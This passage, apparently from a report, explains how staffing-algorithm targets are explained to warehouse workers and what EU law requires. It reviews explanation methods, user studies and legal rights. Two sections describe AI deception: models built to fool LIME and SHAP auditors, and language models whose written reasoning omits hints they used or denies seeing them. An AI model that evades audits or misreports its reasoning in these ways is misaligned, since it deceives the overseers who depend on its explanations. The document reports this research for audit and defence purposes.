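Two correct methods can explain the same target differently. Shapley's rule, which averages over orders, gave 2.5 workers for the sale and 1.5 for Thursday. An analyst could instead remove one input at a time from the finished target. Without the sale, the target falls from 21.7 to 18.7, so the sale is worth 3 workers. Without Thursday, it falls to 19.7, so Thursday is worth 2. These figures show what would happen without each input, but they add up to 5, while the whole difference is only 4.

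Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared most about differences in which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether an input raised or lowered the result. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described either settling such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to settle them.

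*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) offers a more objective test, which adds up the effects an explanation assigns to each input and measures how closely the total reproduces the model's predictions on new data. No method was best in every case. When the inputs were independent of one another, partial dependence, which averages the model's predictions with one input held fixed, was slightly better than SHAP. SHAP was better when inputs moved together, as they usually do in real data. At the depot, inputs would move together if the customer usually held its sales on Thursdays.

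The same study damaged explanations to test whether common quality scores would detect the damage. Two scores that reward short or concentrated explanations rated the damaged version higher. A neat explanation with two clear causes may therefore score well even if it describes the model poorly.

Somebody can also design a model so that explanation software gives misleading results. SHAP and an older method, LIME, work by feeding the model many artificial cases and recording its output. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detected these artificial cases and gave harmless outputs for them, while making biased decisions about real people. A staffing program built this way could cut hours at one site while its attributions listed only the weather. Researchers are still working on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). Most employers have no reason to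 do this, but an auditor who suspects deception should test the program on real past shifts and not rely on the vendor's attributions.

A staffing target depends on a high level of demand, not the average, and a company with many sites also needs forecasts that add up across them. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (2026) found no earlier work that adapted explanation methods to forecasts of this kind. If a target rises because demand has become less predictable, an attribution of the average forecast would miss the reason.

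### Reasons written by a language model

If an operator asks a language model for a roster, the model can also give fluent reasons for it. Many current models also write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads to the answer. The reasons and the chain of thought may not accurately record how the model chose the staffing numbers.

To test whether a model's stated reasons reflect what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasons mention the hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 showing that written reasons often justify an answer after the fact, and a 2025 study showing that models trained to reason at length rarely mentioned hints that had influenced them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models sometimes denied seeing any hint while using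 it in their answer.

How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, when given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Another study found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only hints that appeal to a user's opinion.

A model's internal state can be more informative than its text. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read that state and predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written a word did as well as a second language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the model had finished reasoning did better. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to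 its internal state.

DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently. None of these studies involved rosters, but an employer can run the hint test on its own system. Suppose the documents given to the model include a manager's remark that overtime is over budget. The model proposes 22 workers and writes that Thursdays are busy. If the employer deletes the remark and the model repeatedly proposes 24 workers for the same stated reason, the remark affected the number and the explanation left it out. The employer would need to run both versions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

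A safer use of a language model is to put the results of an ordinary calculation into plain words. The depot's program would supply every figure, and a reviewer could check the wording against the calculation.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should avoid this problem by using models people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

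She also gives the reason that people often know something that is not in the database, and they can only allow for it if they know what the model has already included. A supervisor who hears about a customer's sale should override the target and add workers if the model hasn't included the sale, and leave the target alone if it has. If the supervisor can't read the model, she may count the sale twice or not at all.

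Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns, such as dates and parcel counts. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models improved the predictions much more, because it exposed the same faults that make a staffing target stale, namely errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was produced.

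The main reply is that some patterns don't fit a simple model. Additive models, a popular type of readable model, add up one effect for each input. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they lose accuracy when the data is dominated by combinations of many inputs. The depot has a mild version of this problem, because a sale on a Thursday brings more parcels than the two separate effects would suggest. If all four kinds of shift are equally common, the best additive model gives 21.45 for a Thursday with a sale, which rounds to 21 workers instead of 22. An analyst could correct this by adding a term for that combination, and the model would remain readable, but somebody has to know that the term is needed. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes the same point about physics, where a readable model can match a complex one but takes more specialist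 work to build.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that additive models, which are designed to be readable, can be equally accurate and still show contradictory patterns when trained in different ways. They also found that models using only a few inputs could miss patterns in small groups. Even when staff can read a model's curve, somebody still has to check whether it describes the work accurately.

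In demand forecasting, the loss of accuracy from using simpler models appears to be small. In *Wielding Occam's razor*, Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) compared machine learning with small sets of traditional models on a large collection of retail data. The traditional models included exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast part of the way towards each new result. They concluded that retailers could use the simpler models without sacrificing accuracy. They also acknowledge that machine learning has improved accuracy in field tests and forecasting competitions, so an employer should compare both approaches on its own records.

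A supervisor can do exponential smoothing on paper:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.2 × (workers needed on the last shift − old forecast)

If the forecast is 20 and the shift needed 24, the next forecast is 20.8. If demand rises to an average of 22, the forecast reaches about 21.8 within ten shifts, as long as the depot counts unfinished work. The factor of 0.2 is a choice, and a larger one would make the forecast react faster but also follow chance variation more closely.

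An employer that needs more than this can consult *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (a modern type of additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) did best at predicting quantities.

A readable model shows its assumptions, such as 100 parcels per worker, so a packer can recognise a wrong one. The model can still be out of date. Idaho's formula was simple, but its data was years old.

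### A notice for the depot

The table compares two notices about the same shift. All dates and figures are invented, and the better notice is written as if demand has already risen.

| | Poor notice | Better notice |
|---|---|---|
| The number | The optimal staffing level for Thursday is 22. | The program set 22 workers for the day shift on Thursday 15 October. The supervisor has added one, so 23 will work. |
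| How the program works | Our AI system analyses many factors. | It forecasts 2,000 parcels. At 100 parcels per worker, that is 20 people. It adds about two so that at least four shifts in five have enough. |
| Why this shift | Main factors: sale (+2.5), Thursday (+1.5). | An ordinary day without a sale gets about 18. Thursday adds about 1.5 and the sale about 2.5. |
| Age of the data | | The parcel records run from January to December 2025. We last timed the work in March 2024. |
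| Recent record | Forecast accuracy: 92%. | Of the last 20 shifts, 10 ran short. We plan for no more than four. Shifts needed two more workers on average than the program forecast. |
| What would change it | | The program would set 24 if it forecast 2,180 parcels, or if the standard were 91 parcels per worker. |
| What the program does not know | | Loads announced after noon the day before, the size of parcels, and missed breaks. |
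| What you can check | | Can you handle 100 parcels in a shift and take all your breaks? Are parcels left at the end? Please write it in the shift log. |
| Who can change it | Contact support with any questions. | The shift supervisor can change today's number. The planning analyst will correct the forecast by 22 October and post the result here. |

The poor notice includes a faithful attribution, and its accuracy figure is based on the period before demand rose, when the typical error was 1.6 workers on a forecast of 20, or 8%. But the figure has no date, so staff cannot tell that it describes last year.

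The depot should fill in the recent record automatically from the log it uses for its control charts, because a figure typed in once will soon be out of date. It should also leave no line blank. If nobody knows when the work was last timed, the notice should read "date unknown", which gives staff a good reason to ask for a new timing.

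## Testing whether staff understand

The better notice for the depot gives a packer the dates, the recent errors and the conditions under which the target would change. Setting her some tasks shows whether she can use this information. Understanding a target means being able to do four things with it.

| Ability | Question for a packer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how the target changes | The forecast rises from 2,000 to 2,200 parcels. What will the program set? | 24 instead of 22 |
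| Name what the program does not know | A customer rings at four o'clock to announce an extra load for tomorrow. Does tomorrow's target include it? | No, it leaves out loads announced after noon |
| Spot a wrong target | Of the last 20 shifts, 10 ran short. Is 22 about right? | No, the depot plans for four at most |
| Contest it on relevant grounds | What would you write in the shift log? | Which shifts ran short, how many parcels were left, and a request to correct the forecast |

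Employers more often collect signatures or satisfaction scores. A signature shows only that the notice arrived. Trust is useful only when the target is right, and a packer who trusts a stale target has missed the most important thing about it, which is that it is out of date. It is also easy to make people feel informed. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their understanding of an AI system and their trust in it, and the two ratings rose together. Neither rating measures whether people could have spotted an error by the system.

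In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeling that they understood an AI with their ability to predict its decisions. They showed 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Coloured highlighting marked the part of each curve that supposedly determined its class. After 20 practice rounds with the answers, participants had to predict the AI's decision on 20 new curves. For some groups, the researchers had shifted the highlighting so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct part.

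In the two groups with the worst highlighting, people predicted 54% and 53% of decisions correctly, hardly better than tossing a coin. Yet 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% of the group with perfect highlighting. Across the whole study, people's ratings had little connection with their scores.

Perfect highlighting did not help everyone either. Of the 51 people who had it, 23 got 16 or more answers right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could then name the pattern the AI used. The task was deliberately abstract, so packers may do better with parcels, which they know. But the result is a reason not to assume that most people who receive a faithful explanation will understand it.

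### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People who can predict a model's output well can still be bad at noticing when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in experiments with 3,800 paid online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some workers saw its calculation, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the result. Every version predicted essentially the same price for each apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

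People who saw the simple model with its sums were clearly the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its sums, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added a fixed sum for each bathroom. People who could see that sum corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

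Two further experiments suggest why. When people wrote down their own price for every apartment before seeing the model, those who saw the sums corrected its mistakes as well as everyone else. When a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the sums almost disappeared. The researchers think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment, and that an earlier guess at the model's price may have moved their own estimate closer to it.

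A depot can easily copy the first remedy by having the supervisor write down a number before she opens the program. The second is harder to copy because an outdated labour standard makes every shift wrong by a similar amount, so no single shift stands out the way an apartment with three bathrooms does. The nearest equivalent is a prominent line at the top of the notice giving the number of recent shifts that ran short.

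In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept an AI's answer. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%.

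The average combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes. Most people working alone got the reviews the AI misjudged right, so its mistakes were probably obvious enough to make people wary. A stale target is rarely that obvious, at least to someone who sees only her own shifts.

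### Later evidence

Both sets of experiments are several years old, and the participants were online workers, not staff doing their own jobs. Later studies have mostly confirmed that explanations add little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, found that people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw only the answer. That would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, where it could have been chance.

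Haag also compared kinds of explanation and estimated gains of 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, though the differences between them could be due to chance. The depot's better notice relies partly on a counterfactual. The estimate for counterfactuals is very uncertain, with a range from −0.26 to 0.21, and the tasks involved picking one of several categories rather than comparing a condition with the day's work. Still, the depot has no good reason to assume that its counterfactual line helps until it has tested it.

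*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that fluent explanations from language models made people rely more on an AI's predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people slower, which matters to a supervisor with a shift about to start.

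Other studies found that explanations helped. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed an AI when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Explanations raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and people did not become measurably less likely to override wrong advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online participants sorted radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and those who saw explanations did better.

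The results may be mixed partly because some studies told people the correct answer afterwards and others did not. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people working with an AI against either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people got explanations but no feedback on the correct answer, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, it did better by 0.3, though the uncertainty range includes zero.

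Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none gave it to a random half of participants, so something else about those ten may explain the difference. Feedback alone is not enough, because Bansal and colleagues told people after every answer whether they had been right and still found no overall gain from explanations. But feedback costs the depot almost nothing. The depot can post the number of workers each shift turned out to need, including those needed for leftover parcels, next to the number the program had set.

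### Experiments with people at work

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from experiments on people doing their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects, spending about ten seconds on each. They all saw an AI's quality score for each board, and a random half also saw a heatmap of where the AI had detected possible faults. The heatmap improved performance by 7.7 percentage points. In a second experiment, heatmaps improved radiologists' performance at finding lesions in chest X-rays by 4.7 points.

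These effects are large compared with the meta-analysis, and the factory task copied the workers' real one. But the 9,600 assessments came from only 48 workers, and the uncertainty range is 3.3 to 12.0 points. The AI also made few errors. Its reported accuracy implies that it missed two of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged three of the 172 sound ones. Much of the gain probably came from workers following correct scores more readily, so the experiment is weaker evidence about catching the AI's mistakes.

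A heatmap also points to a place on the board where the worker can look to see whether a part is missing. Few staffing explanations can be checked this way. A packer can compare "We assume 100 parcels per worker" with her own count, but "Sale: +2.5 workers" gives her nothing to look at.

None of these experiments tested staff on a staffing target, and none measured whether people appealed more successfully. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouses based on workers' accounts, notes that few studies of algorithmic management examine what workers experience. An employer or union that wants to know whether a notice works will therefore have to test it.

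### A test for the depot

The test consists of 20 short scenarios about an invented depot, so that nobody can answer from memory. Each scenario gives a target and some facts about recent shifts, and asks whether the target is about right or too low. The target is stale in ten of them, but staff should not know how many. At 30 seconds each, the scenarios take ten minutes.

The scenarios should be hard to solve with a simple rule such as "old data is bad".

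| Facts in the scenario | Right answer | What a mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel records end ten months ago. 3 of the last 20 shifts ran short. | About right | The reader takes old data as proof of an error |
| The parcel records end last month. Nobody has timed the work for three years. 10 of the last 20 shifts ran short. | Too low | The reader takes new records as proof of accuracy |
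| 2 of the last 20 shifts ran short. On 12 others, staff skipped breaks to finish. | Too low | The reader counts only leftover parcels |
| 3 of the last 20 shifts ran short, including last night's. | About right | The reader gives one bad night too much weight |

A lottery decides who receives the notice first, because volunteers would probably do better even without it. Half the staff get the notice with each scenario, filled in for the invented depot. The other half see only what staff would normally see, such as the target, the day and the parcels left from the night before, and receive the notice for their real shifts a few weeks later. A third group could receive the poor notice, with its attribution and undated accuracy figure. If that group accepts more stale targets than staff with no notice, the depot has reproduced the effect that Bansal and colleagues found.

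Somebody who guesses gets 10 right on average. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to answer 20 two-way questions, and 21,700 of them contain 15 or more right answers, so

chance of 15 or more right by guessing = 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 = 2.1%

If 50 people all guessed, about one would score 15 or more. A score of 14 is less convincing, because guessing produces 14 or more nearly 6% of the time. Some people who do understand will also miss the threshold. A packer who can judge four targets in five correctly still has about a 20% chance of scoring below 15. Because the test is unreliable for individuals, the depot should use it to grade the notice instead.

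The total score can also mislead. A packer who calls every target too low scores 10 out of 20, catching all ten stale targets but wrongly rejecting all ten sound ones. Suppose staff without the notice catch four stale targets and accept eight sound ones, while staff with it catch eight and accept four. Both groups score 12, but the notice has only made people more suspicious. The depot should report stale targets caught and sound targets accepted separately, and set a standard for each in advance, such as seven out of ten. Someone guessing at random would meet both standards about 3% of the time.

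Larger groups make it possible to detect smaller differences. If scores vary between people by about four questions, which is near the top of the range in Baer and colleagues' study, two groups of 40 will usually be enough to detect a difference of 2.5 questions, while with two groups of ten the difference would have to be about five. A small depot would have to pool its results with other sites that use the same notice.

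The other abilities need separate questions. If the depot combined all the questions into one score, a packer who answered ten easy questions about the formula correctly and guessed the rest would probably reach 15, even if they could not recognise a stale target.

To test whether staff can contest a target, the depot can ask them to write two or three sentences for the shift log. Two people then mark the answers independently, without knowing which staff had the notice. An analyst can't act on "This is unfair", even if it is true, but can check "We ran short on 10 of the last 20 shifts and you plan for four". The analyst can also check "I can do 100 parcels, but only if I skip my break", and the markers should accept it even though it challenges the labour standard rather than the forecast.

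If the notice fails, a few practice rounds may help more than extra text. In Baer and colleagues' study, the group with accurate highlighting predicted better than chance after about seven rounds with answers. The depot could take ten old shifts, ask staff to judge each target, and then show them how many workers the shift needed. The test itself would have to use different shifts.

### Time, language and fear

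Staff should take the test under the conditions in which they will read the notice. If a supervisor has two minutes to read it before the shift starts, she should have two minutes in the test. Giving another group unlimited time shows how many stale targets people miss because they are rushed. If people catch eight with unlimited time but only four in two minutes, the notice may be clear but too long, or the employer may need to pay staff for more time to read it.

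Staff can also score badly on a good explanation because of its language. Phrases such as "labour standard" and "ran short" are hard for someone who learned English at work, and a translator who doesn't know the depot may get them wrong. Packers who speak the language should try out the translation first. The employer can then randomly give bilingual staff either the English version or the translation. If they score 15 in their first language and 11 in English, the wording is at fault. Staff who find reading difficult should be able to hear the questions.

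Staff may hide what they understand if they fear their manager will read their answers. A packer on a temporary contract, for example, may see that a target is too low but tick "about right". The union or an outside researcher should therefore run the test, keep the names and give the employer only group results. Even group results can expose people in small groups, such as a night shift of five, so these should be combined with others.

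It also helps to ask staff, after each scenario, whether they would report the problem at work. If they catch eight of the ten stale targets but would report only one, a clearer notice will not help much. The depot should instead find out what happened to the last few people who complained.

### Representatives who examine the system

Expecting every packer to become an analyst is unrealistic. All of Baer and colleagues' participants had degrees, yet fewer than half predicted a simple rule reliably from a perfect explanation. Idaho's budget formula was also simple, but it took paid experts to examine because the data behind it was difficult. An alternative is to train a few representatives, chosen by the staff or their union, to examine the system on everyone's behalf.

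Representatives would also see more than any one worker can. After demand rises at the depot, half of all shifts run short, but a packer who works five shifts has an even chance of seeing no more than two short ones. Even before the rise, two or more short shifts in five would have happened about 18% of the time. A representative with the log for 20 shifts would probably find at least eight short ones, enough to reach the depot's alarm level.

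Representatives need the override log, the forecast errors, the dates of the records and the labour standards, and the right to run test cases through the program. They also need paid time, protection from dismissal and a budget for an outside analyst. Training should not come only from the vendor, whose course will probably cover how the program works more than how it fails. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses helped people perform better with it on a control task, so training should include examples of targets that went wrong.

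Delegation has drawbacks. A representative who meets the planning team every week may come to share its view of the target, and one who covers six depots may have no time to read the logs. Rotating the role and publishing the representatives' questions with the employer's answers would help with the first problem. Staff still have to report what no log contains, such as skipped breaks, so they need to be able to recognise a wrong target even if someone else proves the error.

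The depot or the union can test representatives with a harder exercise than the 20 scenarios. Representatives receive three months of records from an invented depot, where completed work never exceeds what the workers on the roster can handle. The forecast error is close to zero, and no chart shows an obvious problem. A well-trained representative should ask how many parcels were still on the floor.

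## What the law requires employers to explain

An employer might not tell a representative how many parcels were left on the floor unless the law requires it. As of December 2026, most legal rights to an explanation cover decisions about one person, such as a lost shift or a dismissal. They seldom cover the decision to put 22 people on a shift. The laws that do cover it mostly require employers to consult staff or protect their health, and don't expressly require them to tell staff how old the data is.

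### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, protects anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, including employees and people who receive public services. Article 22 covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 15, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

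Lawyers argued for years about whether those words create a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her as a bad risk. The credit company told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal.

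The court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If her real credit profile differed from the score she received, the company also has to explain why. It can't meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step, since neither would be concise and easy to understand. Nor can it use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse for not explaining it.

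For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The experiments Haag reviewed found no clear benefit from this kind of counterfactual explanation. A company could therefore satisfy a court with an explanation that may not help the person who receives it.

The company had also claimed a trade secret. Under Austrian law, people generally had no right to access their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret, but the court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An employer in the EU therefore can't simply claim a trade secret and refuse, as Idaho did with its budget formula, but the worker may still receive only part of the calculation.

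An employer can accurately explain a model that is out of date, and the judgment does not require the model to be right. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the right of access lets people check what an organisation holds about them. If the depot's records show that a packer handled 95 parcels when she handled 105, she can have the figure corrected. But the standard of 100 parcels per worker is not data about her, so these rules give her no clear way to make the depot time the work again.

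### The AI Act after its postponement

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) imposes duties that depend on how risky a system is. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment systems that evaluate performance, assign tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or make decisions about working conditions, promotion or dismissal. The list probably covers a program that chooses packers for a shift by their speed, but probably not one that only forecasts parcels and divides by 100.

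Before employers use a high-risk system at the workplace, Article 26 requires them to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that the system will apply to them. This duty doesn't extend to explaining how the system reaches its results.

Article 10 of the act comes closer to addressing stale data. It requires developers to use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Under Article 26, an employer that controls the data going into the system must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Records from before a large change in the work might fail that test, but neither article gives workers the right to see the dates of the data.

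Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an employer or public body bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that the software didn't make alone.

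Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new date covers employment. The duty to inform staff and the rules on data quality therefore do not yet apply.

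The status of Article 86 is less clear. The omnibus does not name it among the postponed provisions, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But the omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. A worker could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is already part of the act. Staff would be unwise to rely on Article 86 until a court decides.

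The omnibus also leaves out many older systems. If an employer starts using a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, the act will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private warehouse that installs a program in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore remain outside the rules, although neglected programs are the most likely to be out of date. It is unclear whether refitting a forecast to new records would count as a change in design.

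A training duty already applies to all AI systems, whatever their level of risk. Employers used to have to ensure that staff who operate these systems knew enough about AI. Since the omnibus, they have to take measures to support that knowledge. The duty would help the supervisor and the planning analyst more than the packers, who receive the target but don't run the program.

The AI Act's definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their results, so a fixed formula that people have written out in full, such as one nurse for a set number of beds, probably falls outside the act. The GDPR, however, applies to automated processing of any kind.

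### The Platform Work Directive

Platform workers have stronger rights on paper than other employees. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers businesses that provide services at clients' request and at least partly online. It applies only if the service depends on organising paid work by individuals and the business uses automated systems to monitor people or to make or support decisions about them.

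The definition covers more than food delivery, the usual example. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) calls it a common misconception that only gig companies are in scope. An interpreting service like LanguageLine could well qualify for any work done in the EU, because clients request interpreters remotely and software schedules them. A parcel depot is harder to classify. Its customers may book online, but a court would have to decide whether organising the packers' work is an essential component of an online service or just part of running a warehouse.

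The directive covers decisions that software takes or supports, so a manager's approval does not remove the worker's rights. A platform must tell people in writing which kinds of decision its systems make, what data they use, and the main parameters and how much each one counts. It must provide this information by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever somebody asks.

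People can also ask for a written or spoken explanation of a particular decision. The platform must name a contact person who has the training and authority to discuss the reasons. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must give a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also act to prevent a repeat, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

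At least every two years, the platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how individual decisions by its systems affect people. The people in charge of the evaluation must have the power to override the software, which Australia's aged care assessors lacked. But the evaluation concerns effects on workers, and the directive does not expressly require anyone to compare a forecast with actual demand or to publish the dates of the records. A target can also go wrong within a month, when the next evaluation may be nearly two years away.

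Member states had to put all this into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites a count by the news site EUobserver. It adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three states that had put the rules into law, not including Lithuania, and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft (*EU*, 2026).

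According to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, did not find the delay especially surprising or dramatic, since several countries had recently held elections or were about to. She was more worried that some governments, such as the Czech one, could use the new law to weaken existing protections. The European Commission can take late states to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

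The delay matters to workers because a directive binds governments. Somebody who works for a private platform in Germany generally can't sue the platform under the directive and has to wait for a German law. In the meantime, the GDPR still applies.

### One worker or the whole shift

Suppose the depot's program sets a target of 22 workers for a Thursday that needs 24. It then draws up a roster that leaves out one packer who normally works on Thursdays. Another packer is on the roster but handles only 95 parcels and gets a warning. The three European laws treat these decisions differently.

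| Decision | GDPR | AI Act, from December 2027 | Platform Work Directive, if the depot is a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 workers for the shift | No, because it is not about an identifiable person | Probably not high-risk | Staff must learn that the program makes this kind of decision, but a right to an explanation of the number is doubtful |
| One packer loses her shift | Yes, if software alone decided and the loss is serious enough | Probably, if the program chose her by behaviour or personal traits | Yes |
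| One packer gets a warning | Only if software alone issued it and it has serious effects | Probably, if the program evaluated her performance | Yes |

The duty in the first row of the last column comes from a clause in Article 9 of the directive. It requires platforms to disclose all categories of automated decisions that affect people "in any manner", even if the effect is not significant. A staffing level affects the people on the shift. But the clause only requires disclosure of the category, so the depot could comply by writing that a program sets the number of packers.

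The packer who lost her shift may have an indirect way to question the target. If the program ranked the packers and stopped at 22, that number is part of the reason she has no work. She could argue that it belongs to the procedure "actually applied" in her case. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave this argument some support when it noted that the "logic involved" can concern both personal data and other data. The depot would answer that the court's final ruling refers only to how software uses personal data, and that a parcel forecast contains none. Neither side could be confident of winning.

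She would also have to show that no person really made the decision. An employer can't always avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a manager click "approve". In an earlier case on credit scores, SCHUFA Holding (2023), the same court treated a score as an automated decision because the company that received it relied on it heavily. A supervisor who has seven seconds to check each assignment may be relying on the system in a similar way, although SCHUFA was not about employment.

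The packers who did get a shift have a weaker legal claim to an explanation. The 22 of them do the work of 24, but the program made no individual decision about any of them that they could ask the depot to explain. When a stale target is too low, most of the people it harms are in this group.

Public services are different because an allocation usually concerns one named person. In the EU, a care budget like Idaho's or a funding level like Australia's would be an individual decision based on personal data, so the client could ask for an explanation if software alone had set it. The client could also have a wrong answer on the assessment form corrected.

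Staff also have collective rights under EU Directive 2002/14/EC, which entitles workers' representatives to information and consultation on decisions likely to substantially change how an employer organises work. It covers firms with at least 50 employees or sites with at least 20, depending on which threshold the country chose. The AI Act leaves these duties in place (Recital 92). Introducing a program that sets all staffing levels could easily be a substantial change, but a forecast that slowly goes out of date involves no new decision and may never lead to consultation.

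The Platform Work Directive also contains a safety rule that could apply to the whole shift. Platforms may not use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their physical or mental health, and they must assess the risks. This rule also covers decisions that affect workers in any manner. A target that forces 22 people to skip their breaks could violate it, even if staff received a perfect explanation of the number.

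### Secret scores and warehouse quotas in the United States

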